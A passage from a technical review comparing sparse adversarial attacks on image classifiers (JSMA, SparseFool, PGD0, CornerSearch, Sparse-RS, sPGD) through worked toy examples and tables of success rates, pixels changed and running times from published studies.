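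An attacker who keeps the small step can still succeed in other ways. At k = 3, PGD0 keeps a, b and d and succeeds. Random restarts could also help at k = 2, since a run may start on one of the three pairs, out of ten, that can cross the boundary. A single larger step from the stuck position also works. With a step of 0.2 times the weights, the gain is 0.25 for d and 0.21 for a, so the projection keeps the change to d instead of the change to a. As a result, a returns to 0.9, d falls to 0.3, and the lead becomes 0.65.

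| Attack | Pixels changed | Final lead |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, raising pixels | a, b, c, e | 1.8 |
| JSMA, lowering pixels | d, e | −1.1 (fails) |
| SparseFool, λ = 1 | a, b, d | 0.06 |
| SparseFool, λ = 3 | all five | 3.8 |
| PGD0, k = 2, large step | b, d | 1.4 |
| PGD0, k = 2, small step | a, b | −0.1 (fails) |

### Ranking by gradient or by gradient times range

Pixel a causes most of these differences because it has the steepest derivative but almost no room to change. JSMA, SparseFool and PGD0 with small steps all rank pixels by some form of the derivative, so they choose pixel a first. PGD0 with large steps ranks pixels by the derivative times the available range, so it ranks pixel a last.

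The two rankings differ most when steep derivatives fall on pixels that are already close to a limit. *Mind the Box* gives a rough idea of how many extra changes this can cause for SparseFool. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best l1 step of total size ε changes more than 2ε values on average, because a value chosen for its weight alone can move by one half on average. An attack that also took into account how far each value can move would favour those with the most room and need to change fewer of them.

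Any of the three methods can use the available range. Taylor JSMA, Combey and colleagues' variant, multiplies the derivatives by this range. In the example, it would choose b and c and succeed in one step. It would not find the better pair, b and d, because it only raises pixels. Combey and colleagues did not include a version that works in both directions in their experiments because the range has to be measured differently for each direction, and they wanted to keep the code simple. That version would also choose b and c, since it moves both pixels of a pair the same way. SparseFool would find b and d if it minimised changes as fractions of the available range.

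The example exaggerates the benefit, however. Combey and colleagues report that Taylor JSMA was better overall, but that Weighted JSMA, which lacks the range correction, did better on a large part of the images. On a linear classifier, that could happen only through the sign conditions or the choice of pairs, because the derivative times the range is the exact effect of moving a pixel to its limit. In a network, that product is an estimate that assumes the derivative stays the same over the whole range. The assumption is least safe for the pixels that move furthest, which are the ones the range correction favours.

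### One pixel and a curved score

The second classifier takes the assumption to an extreme. It has a single grey pixel x, which starts at 0, and the target's lead is

g = 8x(1 − x) − 1

The lead is −1 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to −1 at x = 1. It is positive between about 0.146 and 0.854, so greys in that range cause the error, but black and white do not. At x = 0 the derivative is 8 and the pixel can increase by 1. Multiplying these gives a predicted gain of 8 from turning the pixel white, but the actual gain is 0.

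JSMA needs the single-pixel map of Papernot and colleagues here. The derivative has the right sign, so with θ = 1 the attack sets x to 1. The lead is −1 again, the pixel leaves the search set because it has reached its limit, and the attack fails. Any θ up to about 0.85 works. With θ = 0.1, for example, x goes to 0.1 and then to 0.2, where the lead is 0.28. However, smaller values usually require changing more pixels, so θ = 1 changes fewer pixels on some images but fails to find an attack on others.

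PGD0 with k = 1 has a related problem. There is only one derivative, so dividing by the l1 norm leaves just its sign, and each step has length η. With η = 10, the first step moves the pixel to 10, and the projection clips it to 1. The derivative there is −8, so the next step moves the pixel to −9, and the projection clips it to 0. The pixel keeps alternating between black and white for as long as the attack runs. With η = 0.04, the pixel passes through 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the attack succeeds at 0.16. As with JSMA, steps longer than about 0.854 overshoot the whole region of errors.

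No fixed η solves both examples, because the first needs η above 2.0 and the second needs η below 0.854. Setting η in proportion to the number of pixels works, since an average movement anywhere from 0.41 to 0.85 per pixel succeeds on each, but only because of the numbers chosen here. Shrinking the step during the run is more dependable. The l1 attack in *Mind the Box* starts with a step equal to the full radius of the l1 ball, divides it by 1.5 when the number of changed values stops falling, and never lets it go below a tenth of the radius. If PGD0 started at η = 3 and divided it by 1.5 every few iterations, it would solve the first example at once and the second after four reductions.

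SparseFool solves the second example without any adjustment. DeepFool's first three steps take x to 0.125, 0.1458 and 0.1464, getting shorter as x approaches the boundary, and its margin then takes x to 0.149. The solver has only one pixel to move, so it returns the same point, where the lead is slightly above 0. With λ = 3, the pixel goes to 0.448, which also works.

This success makes SparseFool look better than it is. With a single pixel, DeepFool's l2 solution is already the sparsest one, so the solver adds nothing. In a real image, the solver has to replace DeepFool's many small changes with a few large ones, which can overshoot a curved region as JSMA's do.

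It is unclear how often a real attack depends on an intermediate colour. CornerSearch, the black-box attack from Croce and Hein, tries only black and white for each greyscale pixel and only the eight extreme colours for each colour pixel, so it would find nothing in the second example. But it does well on real networks, which suggests that among hundreds of pixels there are usually some that work when set to an extreme colour.

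### How the designs differ

The table sets out the standard form of each attack.

| | JSMA | SparseFool | PGD0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | reach a chosen class within a limit on changes | find a small l1 change that causes any error | find the highest loss with at most k changed pixels |
| What ranks the pixels | for each pair, the target's derivative times the summed derivatives of the other classes | size of the weight in the flat approximation of the boundary | squared movement with small steps, close to derivative times range with large ones |
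| What it selects | colour values, two at a time | colour values, one at a time | whole pixels, k at a time |
| Size of each change | fixed amount θ, usually enough to reach the limit | up to the limit, except for the last value in a round | set by the gradient and η, clipped at the limit |
| Can it undo a choice? | no | only incidentally, in a later round | yes, at every iteration, but rarely with small steps |
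| Target class | required | not needed, but possible | not needed, but possible |
| Parameters | target, direction, θ, limit on changes | λ | k, η, iterations, restarts |
| What it returns | the last image, even if it missed the target | the change, once the label is wrong | an image with up to k changed pixels, which may still be classified correctly |

SparseFool leaves the attacker with less to tune than PGD0 does, which matters when someone reports a failure. In the first example, PGD0 failed at k = 2 with one step size and succeeded with another on the same image, so the failure did not show that no two-pixel attack existed.

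The outputs also need different handling. A failed JSMA run returns an image with many changed pixels and a label the attacker didn't want, so a program has to check the label before it counts the changes. In the first example, a successful PGD0 run at k = 4 with large steps would change b, c, d and e. SparseFool's three changes should instead be compared with the smallest k at which PGD0 succeeds, which is two with large steps and three with small ones.

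## Measured results: success rate, pixels changed and compute

Two conference papers from 2019 compare the attacks on ordinarily trained networks, meaning those trained without attacked images. Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA, and Croce and Hein tested both again along with PGD0. Their results agree closely for SparseFool but not for JSMA, whose results depend heavily on how the researchers choose its target class.

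### SparseFool against JSMA

Modas and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images of MNIST and all 10,000 of CIFAR-10. They recorded how often the label changed, the median percentage of pixels changed in successful attacks, and the average time per image on a GTX Titan X graphics card. JSMA needs a target, so they drew a wrong class at random for each image, but they counted the attack as successful if the network gave any label other than the original.

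| Network and data | Attack | Success rate | Median pixels changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | SparseFool | 99.93% | 1.66% | 0.14 s |
| LeNet, MNIST | JSMA | 95.73% | 4.85% | 0.66 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | SparseFool | 100% | 1.07% | 0.34 s |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 98.12% | 2.25% | 6.28 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SparseFool | 100% | 1.27% | 0.69 s |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 100% | 3.91% | 8.73 s |

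SparseFool did at least as well as JSMA on every measure. It changed between a third and a half as many pixels, and was 5 times as fast on MNIST and 13 to 18 times as fast on CIFAR-10. The larger difference in speed on CIFAR-10 fits the way JSMA works, which is by comparing pairs of values. A CIFAR-10 image has about 15 times as many pairs as an MNIST image, and JSMA took 10 to 13 times as long on it.

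The success rates are close. JSMA's 95.73% on MNIST is hard to compare with the 97.10% that Papernot and colleagues originally reported, because they counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the chosen target.

Modas and colleagues also ran the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients, on 100 images per network. They started by letting it change one pixel and raised the limit until it succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it changed 0.15% to 0.2% of the pixels, about two per image, but took 103 to 167 seconds. On MNIST it took 310 seconds and changed 9.43% of the pixels, far more than SparseFool did.

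SparseFool was the only attack run on ImageNet, because the other two would have taken too long. It changed the predicted label on all 4,000 photographs for each of four networks. The median share of pixels changed ranged from 0.14% on Inception v3 to 0.29% on DenseNet-161, and the average time per image ranged from 5 to 10 seconds. In a 224 × 224 image, 0.29% is about 146 pixels. A 'random' baseline changed as many values in each colour channel as SparseFool typically did, but chose them at random and set them to 0 or 255. It changed the label on 10% to 18% of the images, so most of SparseFool's success comes from which values it changes.

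The same tables appear unchanged in the 2022 thesis by Modas, which therefore doesn't provide independent confirmation.

### Adding PGD0 and CornerSearch

Croce and Hein tested the attacks on Network in Network models, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They wrote their own version of SparseFool and took JSMA from CleverHans, a library of attack implementations.

Croce and Hein also tested CornerSearch, their own black-box attack. It first tries changing each pixel on its own, then combines the most effective changes at random. The combinations grow by one pixel each round until one causes an error or they reach a preset maximum, which was 50 pixels in this test.

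| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST mean pixels | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 mean pixels | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.92 | 46 | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.44 | 12 | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack | 87.9% | 46.04 | 44 | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 9.21 | 7 | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |

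SparseFool again changes far fewer pixels than JSMA, but still far more than necessary. CornerSearch fooled the CIFAR-10 network by changing at most two pixels on about half the images, so SparseFool's median of 12 is at least six times the median number of pixels needed.

PGD0 has no row in this table because it doesn't search for the smallest change. In separate runs at ten pixel budgets, it left lower robust accuracy than SparseFool on both datasets. It was the strongest attack on MNIST at budgets of four pixels or more, and was nearly as strong as CornerSearch on CIFAR-10.

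They give exact figures for a second pair of ordinarily trained networks, which they attacked on 500 images each.

| Data and budget | Accuracy without attack | After SparseFool | After PGD0 | After CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15 pixels | 99.17% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 88.38% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The accuracies without attack are for the full test sets. The CIFAR-10 network withstands ten-pixel changes by PGD0 on only 7% of images. Testing it only with SparseFool would overstate its robustness, because it withstands that attack on more than half of all images.

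### Checking the pixel counts

Modas and colleagues report the percentage of pixels changed, while Croce and Hein report the number. The percentages convert to 13 of 784 pixels on MNIST (1.66%), and to 11 and 13 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 (1.07% and 1.27%). These counts are all within one pixel of Croce and Hein's medians of 12, although the networks and the code were different.

The conversion assumes that the percentages refer to pixels, which is how Modas and colleagues describe them. The CIFAR-10 medians support this reading. As percentages of the 3,072 colour values in an image, the four medians would be 33 (1.07%), 39, 69 and 120 values, all multiples of three. Changing whole pixels, with three values each, always gives multiples of three, but four counts of separate colour values would all be multiples of three only about once in 81 cases.

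For JSMA, the same conversion gives 38 pixels on MNIST and 23 to 40 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein report 46 on MNIST and 47 on CIFAR-10, so the two papers' CIFAR-10 figures differ by up to a factor of two.

The difference between the attacks depends on whether means or medians are compared. On MNIST, SparseFool changes 4.3 times fewer pixels than JSMA by the mean and 3.8 times fewer by the median. JSMA's mean there is nearly twice its median, so comparing the mean from one paper with the median from the other would give a misleading ratio.

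Croce and Hein leave out images that the network already misclassified, while Modas and colleagues include them. This hardly matters on MNIST, where LeNet classifies 99.14% of images correctly, but it matters more on ImageNet, where VGG-16 misclassifies 28%. Misclassified images probably lie closer to a decision boundary than correctly classified ones, so including them would lower the median number of pixels changed.

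### How much the random target costs JSMA

SparseFool moves towards whichever wrong class appears closest, whereas JSMA was given a random target class. Counting any misclassification as a success only partly offsets this disadvantage, because JSMA still chooses every pixel to raise the score of that class.

In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the softmax version of JSMA changed 2.6 times as many pixels for a random target as for the easiest one. When compared with SparseFool on MNIST, JSMA changed 2.9 times as many pixels, so the choice of target could account for most of the difference.

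A later re-run supports the same conclusion. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested all three attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a Network in Network model. It used the official code for SparseFool and PGD0 and took JSMA from Foolbox, another library of attacks. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded by changing at most a given number of pixels.

| Attack | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | Median pixels |
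|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 4.81% | 9.67% | 23.59% | 42.06% | 67.84% | 13 |
| SparseFool | 6.52% | 11.31% | 23.88% | 43.10% | 69.32% | 13 |
| PGD0 | 15.22% | 25.82% | 50.93% | 75.46% | 93.73% | not reported |

JSMA and SparseFool are almost level here. SparseFool's median of 13 agrees with both earlier papers, but JSMA's median is also 13, whereas Croce and Hein found 47 on the same architecture. The choice of target class probably explains much of this difference. JSMA's mean in the re-run, 18.5 pixels, is close to the 15 colour values that Wiyatno and Xu reported for the easiest target on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's mean of 54.5 is close to the 58 changes that Carlini and Wagner reported for a random target with the logit version. This evidence is indirect, because the two libraries may also differ in other ways.

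If the attacker only wants some error, then, JSMA may need no more pixels than SparseFool, provided it has a good target.

In the re-run, PGD0 succeeded on 50.93% of the images with a budget of five pixels, so its equivalent of a median is at most five pixels, compared with 13 for the other two attacks. Dong and colleagues attribute PGD0's strong result at one pixel to its random restarts, which the other two attacks lack.

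### Comparing attacks at a fixed budget

To compare SparseFool with PGD0 under a ten-pixel limit, researchers usually let SparseFool finish and count a success only if it changed at most ten pixels. Zhong and Liu instead project SparseFool's final image onto the l0 ball, which resets the excess pixels to their original colours, and then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

Projection can only help SparseFool. Results within the budget stay the same, and a result over the budget may still cause an error after projection undoes a few of its pixel changes. This will be rare when SparseFool has stopped just past the decision boundary, and more likely with a large λ, which makes the attack aim well beyond it.

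Even with projection, the comparison favours PGD0 in one respect, because PGD0 can spend its entire run looking for the best ten pixels, whereas SparseFool's search does not take the ten-pixel limit into account. It is a fair test of which attack to use for measuring robustness at ten pixels, but a less fair test of how well SparseFool solves the problem it was designed for.

SparseFool's results also depend on its settings. According to Croce and colleagues, the original code stops after 20 rounds by default. In their ImageNet tests, they allowed 60 rounds and set λ to 1, which worked best. Zhong and Liu kept the default of λ = 3. A higher λ generally makes the changes less sparse, so the same attack can look weaker at a fixed pixel budget in one paper than in another.

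### The reversal on ImageNet

In one of Croce and Hein's experiments, SparseFool succeeded more often than PGD0. They attacked a ResNet-50 network on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. With a budget of 100 pixels out of 50,176, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of the images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD0 on 39.3%.

These percentages come from only 89 images, the ones out of 100 that the network classified correctly. SparseFool therefore succeeded on 44 images and PGD0 on 35. If the two results were independent, the gap of ten percentage points would have a standard error of about seven, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

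Larger tests on the full set of ImageNet classes give the opposite order. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 5,000 photographs.

| Attack | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 16.10% | 25.03% | 38.08% | 56.04% | 75.22% |
| PGD0 | 28.26% | 38.77% | 61.11% | 78.79% | 92.61% |

PGD0 leads at every budget, by 12 to 23 percentage points. The task was different, since an error on Restricted ImageNet requires the model to mistake one broad class for another. PGD0's settings may also have contributed. If Croce and Hein used their training step here, each of the 150,528 colour values would have changed by an average of only 0.0008 per iteration, and with steps that small PGD0 tends to keep changing the same pixels it selected at first.

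Croce and colleagues later tuned PGD0's step size and ran it for 2,000 iterations on two ordinary ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With a budget of 50 pixels, the attack raised their error to 87.0% and 81.2%. CornerSearch, which had beaten PGD0 on Restricted ImageNet, reached 82.0% and 72.0% on 100 images. SparseFool reached 43.6% and 42.0%, but with a budget of 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels. Croce and colleagues warn that the two budgets are not directly comparable. Fifty pixels contain 150 colour values, so PGD0 could change up to three times as many values as SparseFool.

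These error rates also include photographs that the networks misclassified before any attack. For some black-box attacks, Croce and colleagues report both the error rate and the success rate on correctly classified images, which implies that the networks were about 76% and 78% accurate before the attacks. On the correctly classified images, PGD0 succeeded about 83% and 76% of the time, and SparseFool about 26% and 25%. SparseFool's error rates are about half of PGD0's, but its success rates are only about a third.

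The same experiment includes the closest result to one for JSMA on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues replaced the saliency map with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and changed one whole pixel at a time, which avoids comparing pairs. With 50 pixels, this variant produced errors of 42.6% and 39.6%, about half of PGD0's. The variant is greedy like JSMA but chooses pixels by a different rule, so these figures are weak evidence of how the original attack would perform.

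The gap was much larger in targeted attacks. With 150 pixels and a random target class, PGD0 succeeded on 62.8% of images for VGG-16 and 67.8% for ResNet-50, while the JSMA variant succeeded on 0.4% and 1.4%. Dong and colleagues used PGD0's default settings on Inception v3 and reached a targeted success rate of 5.56% with 200 pixels and 64.20% with 1,000. The networks and image sizes differ, but such a large difference in PGD0's success rate suggests that its default settings are far too weak for targeted attacks on large photographs.

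### When an attack may give up

SparseFool succeeded on all 89 Restricted ImageNet images, changing a mean of 143.2 pixels and a median of 101. CornerSearch, which could change at most 1,000 pixels, succeeded on 83 images (93.26%), with a mean of 106.7 and a median of 50. Croce and Hein conclude that CornerSearch changes the fewest pixels by both mean and median.

CornerSearch's mean is lower than SparseFool's only if its failures are left out. For six of the 89 images, it found no adversarial example that changed 1,000 pixels or fewer. If each of these counts as 1,001 pixels, the lowest number consistent with the failure, the mean over all 89 images rises to 167, which is higher than SparseFool's. The median is a safer basis for comparison because six failures can shift it only slightly.

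On MNIST, the limit of 50 changed pixels makes little difference. CornerSearch failed on 2.6% of the images, and counting each failure as 51 pixels raises its mean from 9.2 to 10.3, still well below SparseFool's 19.4.

### Running times

The table collects the average time per image in seconds. Croce and Hein's photographs come from Restricted ImageNet and the others from ImageNet.

| Attack | Study | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Photographs |
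|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Modas and colleagues | 0.66 | 6.28 to 8.73 | not run |
| JSMA | Dong and colleagues | not run | 1.19 | not run |
| SparseFool | Modas and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.34 to 0.69 | 4.94 to 10.07 |
| SparseFool | Croce and Hein | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17 |
| SparseFool | Dong and colleagues | not run | 0.29 | 8.38 |
| PGD0, one budget | Croce and Hein | 0.06 | 0.19 | 13 |
| PGD0 | Dong and colleagues | not run | 0.17 | 3.23 |
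| CornerSearch | Croce and Hein | 9.8 | 3.6 | 953 |

Reported times for the same attack vary widely between studies. Croce and Hein's version of SparseFool took 18 times as long on MNIST as the original. They attacked a different network and built their version on Foolbox's code for DeepFool, and their hardware may also have been different. So only times from the same study are worth comparing, and even those depend on how well the researchers programmed each attack.

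For a single budget, PGD0 was faster than SparseFool in both studies that timed it. Measuring robust accuracy at many budgets shrinks this advantage, because PGD0 needs a run for each budget and SparseFool needs only one in total. Ten budgets would take PGD0 about 0.6 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 2.5 for SparseFool, and 1.9 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.0. On Restricted ImageNet, SparseFool's single run takes 17 seconds, which is less than PGD0 takes for two budgets.

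PGD0's running time also depends on how many gradient computations it makes. On the same equipment, the 2,000 iterations in the later ImageNet tests would take roughly ten times as long as Croce and Hein's 200 gradient computations, so PGD0's fastest times and its best success rates come from different experiments.

JSMA is slow mostly because it compares pairs of input values. A run that changes 46 values takes 23 steps and about 46 backward passes through the network, far fewer than PGD0's 200. The softmax version doesn't need those comparisons, so a program that skips them should run much faster than the published times suggest.

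CornerSearch was slower on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although MNIST images are smaller. Its first stage tests only 1,568 altered images on MNIST, compared with 8,192 on CIFAR-10. But each further round tests up to 10,000 combinations, and a typical MNIST image requires changing seven pixels, which takes six rounds, while a typical CIFAR-10 image takes one round. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the first stage alone tests 401,408 altered images, which helps explain the 953 seconds.

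### The three criteria together

All figures are for ordinarily trained networks. Success rates at a fixed number of pixels are untargeted.

| Criterion | JSMA | PGD0 | SparseFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without a common pixel budget | 95.73% on MNIST, 98.12% to 100% on CIFAR-10 (Modas and colleagues; random target, any error counts) | not applicable, since PGD0 always needs a budget | 99.93% on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (Modas and colleagues; any change of label counts) |
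| Success rate within 10 pixels, CIFAR-10 | 42.06% (Dong and colleagues; Foolbox code) | 75.46% (Dong and colleagues; official code, default settings) | 43.10% (Dong and colleagues; official code, default settings) |
| Success rate within 100 pixels, photographs | no result | 78.79% (Dong and colleagues; 5,000 ImageNet images); 39.3% (Croce and Hein; 89 Restricted ImageNet images) | 56.04% (Dong and colleagues; same images as PGD0); 49.4% (Croce and Hein; same images as PGD0) |
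| Median pixels changed, MNIST | 38 (Modas and colleagues; random target, converted from 4.85%); 46 (Croce and Hein; CleverHans code) | no published median | 13 (Modas and colleagues; λ = 1, converted from 1.66%); 12 (Croce and Hein; their own code) |
| Median pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | 23 to 40 (Modas and colleagues; random target, converted from percentages); 47 (Croce and Hein; CleverHans code); 13 (Dong and colleagues; Foolbox code) | at most 5, inferred from a 50.93% success rate at that budget (Dong and colleagues) | 11 to 13 (Modas and colleagues; λ = 3, converted from percentages); 12 (Croce and Hein; their own code); 13 (Dong and colleagues; official code) |
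| Time per image, CIFAR-10 | 1.19 s (Dong and colleagues; Foolbox code); 6.28 to 8.73 s (Modas and colleagues; Titan X card) | 0.17 s (Dong and colleagues; default settings); 0.19 s for one budget (Croce and Hein; 20 iterations, 10 restarts) | 0.29 s (Dong and colleagues; official code); 0.34 to 0.69 s (Modas and colleagues; Titan X card); 1.0 s (Croce and Hein; their own code) |
| Time per image, photographs | not run because of the cost (Modas and colleagues; Dong and colleagues) | 3.23 s (Dong and colleagues; Inception v3); 13 s for one budget (Croce and Hein; ResNet-50) | 8.38 s (Dong and colleagues; Inception v3); 4.94 to 10.07 s (Modas and colleagues; four networks); 17 s (Croce and Hein; ResNet-50) |

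## Whether the three attacks give a trustworthy measure of robustness

The robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value, so the measurement is trustworthy if stronger attacks can't lower it much. This is often the case for PGD0 on ordinarily trained networks. On adversarially trained models, however, the robust accuracy measured with either PGD0 or SparseFool can be more than ten times as high as with stronger attacks. Most of these comparisons leave out JSMA, so there is little direct evidence about it.

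### Tests on adversarially trained models

Croce and Hein attacked models trained on different kinds of attacked images. The l-infinity and l2 models were trained on images with small changes spread over the whole image, and the l0 models on images in which PGD0 had changed at most 20 pixels. The table shows robust accuracy on 500 test images, with at most 15 pixels changed on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. It includes two black-box attacks, CornerSearch and the Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise Attack starts from a successful attack that changes many pixels and then restores as many as it can.

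| Training | Accuracy without attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | Pointwise Attack | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.17% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 98.53% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, l2 | 98.95% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| MNIST, l0 (PGD0) | 96.38% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 55.8% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.38% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 2.2% |
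| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 79.90% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 28.6% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 80.44% | 60.6% | 25.4% | 37.6% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l0 (PGD0) | 82.31% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 64.2% | 46.0% |

Which MNIST model looks most robust depends on the attack. It is the l-infinity model under SparseFool, with 96.0% accuracy, the l0 model under PGD0, and the l2 model under CornerSearch. But CornerSearch fooled the l-infinity model on every image, which makes it the least robust of the four. The lowest accuracy under any attack is 39.8% for the l0 model and 34.0% for the l2 model. With 500 images, that gap has a standard error of about three percentage points, so even the order of those two is uncertain.

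On CIFAR-10, SparseFool, PGD0 and CornerSearch all give the same ranking of the models, but the size of the differences depends on the attack. Training on PGD0 raises robust accuracy from 57.0% to 63.8% when measured with SparseFool, but from 2.2% to 46.0% when measured with CornerSearch. SparseFool misses most of the improvement because it is so weak against the ordinary model.

PGD0 is a poor test of a model trained on PGD0. On MNIST, that model keeps 74.6% accuracy under PGD0 but only 63.6% under SparseFool, even though SparseFool is weaker than PGD0 on every other model in the table. Training may have taught the model to resist the changes that PGD0 tends to find, without making it resist other changes to the same number of pixels. Croce and Hein don't give PGD0's step size or number of iterations for this experiment, so poor settings may also have contributed.

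Modas and colleagues tested an l-infinity-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SparseFool alone. The attack changed a median of 2.44% of the pixels (25 pixels), compared with 1.27% (13 pixels) on their ordinary ResNet-18. They conclude that this training improves robustness to sparse changes only slightly. But the median could also have risen because SparseFool searches less well on the trained model, and telling these explanations apart requires a different attack. CornerSearch's results on CIFAR-10 support their conclusion, but its results on MNIST show that l-infinity training made the model less robust to sparse changes.

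### How a gradient attack misses what a search finds

A model can resist small changes in a way that leaves the gradient uninformative about large ones. Suppose a network passes each pixel through a function h that equals 0 up to a brightness of 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.6, and stays at 1 after that. Two ReLUs are enough to build it. The image has a grey pixel P at 0.5 and a black pixel Q at 0, and the wrong class's lead is

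g = h(P) + 4h(Q) − 3.5

The lead starts at −3. If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, a common limit in l-infinity training on MNIST, changing Q has no effect, and the attacker's best option is to brighten P, which raises the lead to −2.5. The model is therefore robust to every change within that limit. But turning Q white raises the lead to 1, so changing one pixel can fool the model.

The derivative of the lead is 5 for P and 0 for Q. With k = 1, PGD0 brightens P and fails, whatever its step size, unless a random restart begins with Q changed. SparseFool gives Q a weight of 0 and never selects it. CornerSearch tries each pixel in black and in white, so it finds the answer after trying at most four images.

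MNIST digits consist mostly of black and white pixels, with some grey ones along the edges of the strokes. A network with thresholds like h would give useful derivatives only at those edges. This could explain why CornerSearch succeeded so much more often than PGD0 on the l-infinity model, but Croce and Hein did not check the model's gradients.

The tests of the σ-map attacks, which allow only moderate changes to each pixel, fit this explanation. With that limit, the gradient attack σ-PGD left a lower robust accuracy than the search attack σ-CornerSearch on all ten models tested. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, for example, robust accuracy was 27.6% under σ-PGD and 52.4% under σ-CornerSearch. Without the limit, CornerSearch beat PGD0 on seven of the ten. Gradients are more accurate over short distances, so an attack that relies on them should do better when pixels can't change much. The σ-map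 tests also allowed more changed pixels, 50 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, which probably made random combinations less effective.

The projection can also move the image away from the gradient's direction, even if every derivative is accurate. Zhong and Liu consider this the main cause of the failures of gradient attacks in the l0 ball.

### Sparse-RS: random search over sets of pixels

Croce and colleagues avoid both problems in Sparse-RS by not using gradients at all. The attack starts with k random pixels and gives each one a random extreme colour, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. It then repeats these steps:

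1. Replace some of the k pixels with the same number of randomly chosen others.
2. Restore the original colours of the pixels that left the set, and give the new ones random extreme colours.
3. Run the network on the result, and keep it only if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has fallen.

The attack replaces many pixels in early steps and only a few in later ones. Every candidate has at most k changed pixels, so it needs no projection.

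Croce and colleagues also work out how long the search takes on a linear classifier whose pixels are all 0 or 1, if it replaces one pixel at a time. Let d be the number of pixels, and suppose the attacker would be satisfied with any k of the m most useful ones. If i of the current pixels already belong to that group, a random replacement adds another with probability

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k)

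The first factor is the chance of removing a pixel outside the group, and the second is the chance of adding one from inside it. The expected number of network evaluations is the sum of the inverse of their product from i = 0 to i = k − 1. For an MNIST-sized image with 784 pixels and k = 10, finding ten pixels that all rank among the best 100 takes about 243 evaluations, but finding exactly the best ten takes about 12,000. Random search is therefore practical when many sets of pixels would work, but it becomes slow if there are only a few.

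In the experiments, Sparse-RS used up to 10,000 network evaluations per image, and PGD0 ran for 2,000 iterations. The table converts the reported error rates to robust accuracies. The original JSMA was not run, so the JSMA results are for a variant that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

| Model | Budget | JSMA variant | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 50 pixels | 57.4% | not comparable | 13.0% | 1.8% |
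| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 pixels | 60.4% | not comparable | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 50 colour values | not run | 56.4% | not run | 7.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 colour values | not run | 58.0% | not run | 11.2% |
| l2-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 24 pixels | not run | not run | 31.3% | 14.3% |
| l1-trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 24 pixels | not run | not run | 27.3% | 19.0% |

The ImageNet networks had ordinary training, so PGD0 can miss many attacks even when a network has no defence. On CIFAR-10, the l2-trained model looks slightly more robust than the l1-trained one under PGD0, but less robust under Sparse-RS.

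Croce and colleagues also ran the JSMA variant with gradients estimated from the network's outputs. This lowered the robust accuracy to 50.4% on VGG-16 and 55.2% on ResNet-50, so the attack worked better with estimated gradients than with exact ones. Errors in the estimates may have led the attack to try pixels it would otherwise have ignored.

A gradient-free attack can also test models whose gradients take too much computation to obtain. The MNIST classifiers ABS and Binary ABS run 50 steps of gradient descent, with many repetitions, for every prediction. With a limit of 12 changed pixels, the Pointwise Attack had left them with 69% and 77% robust accuracy. Sparse-RS reduced these figures to 45% and 49% on 100 images.

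### sPGD: separate variables for position and colour

Zhong and Liu kept the gradients but changed how the attack uses them. Their attack, sPGD, writes the altered image as

x′ = x + m × p

where p is a proposed change for every colour value in the image, and m is a mask that equals 1 for the k pixels that the attack currently changes and 0 for the rest. The attack updates p with sign steps, as in l-infinity PGD, and clips it so that x + p stays between 0 and 1. To choose the mask, it keeps a continuous score for every pixel, raises or lowers these scores along the gradient, and sets m to 1 for the k highest.

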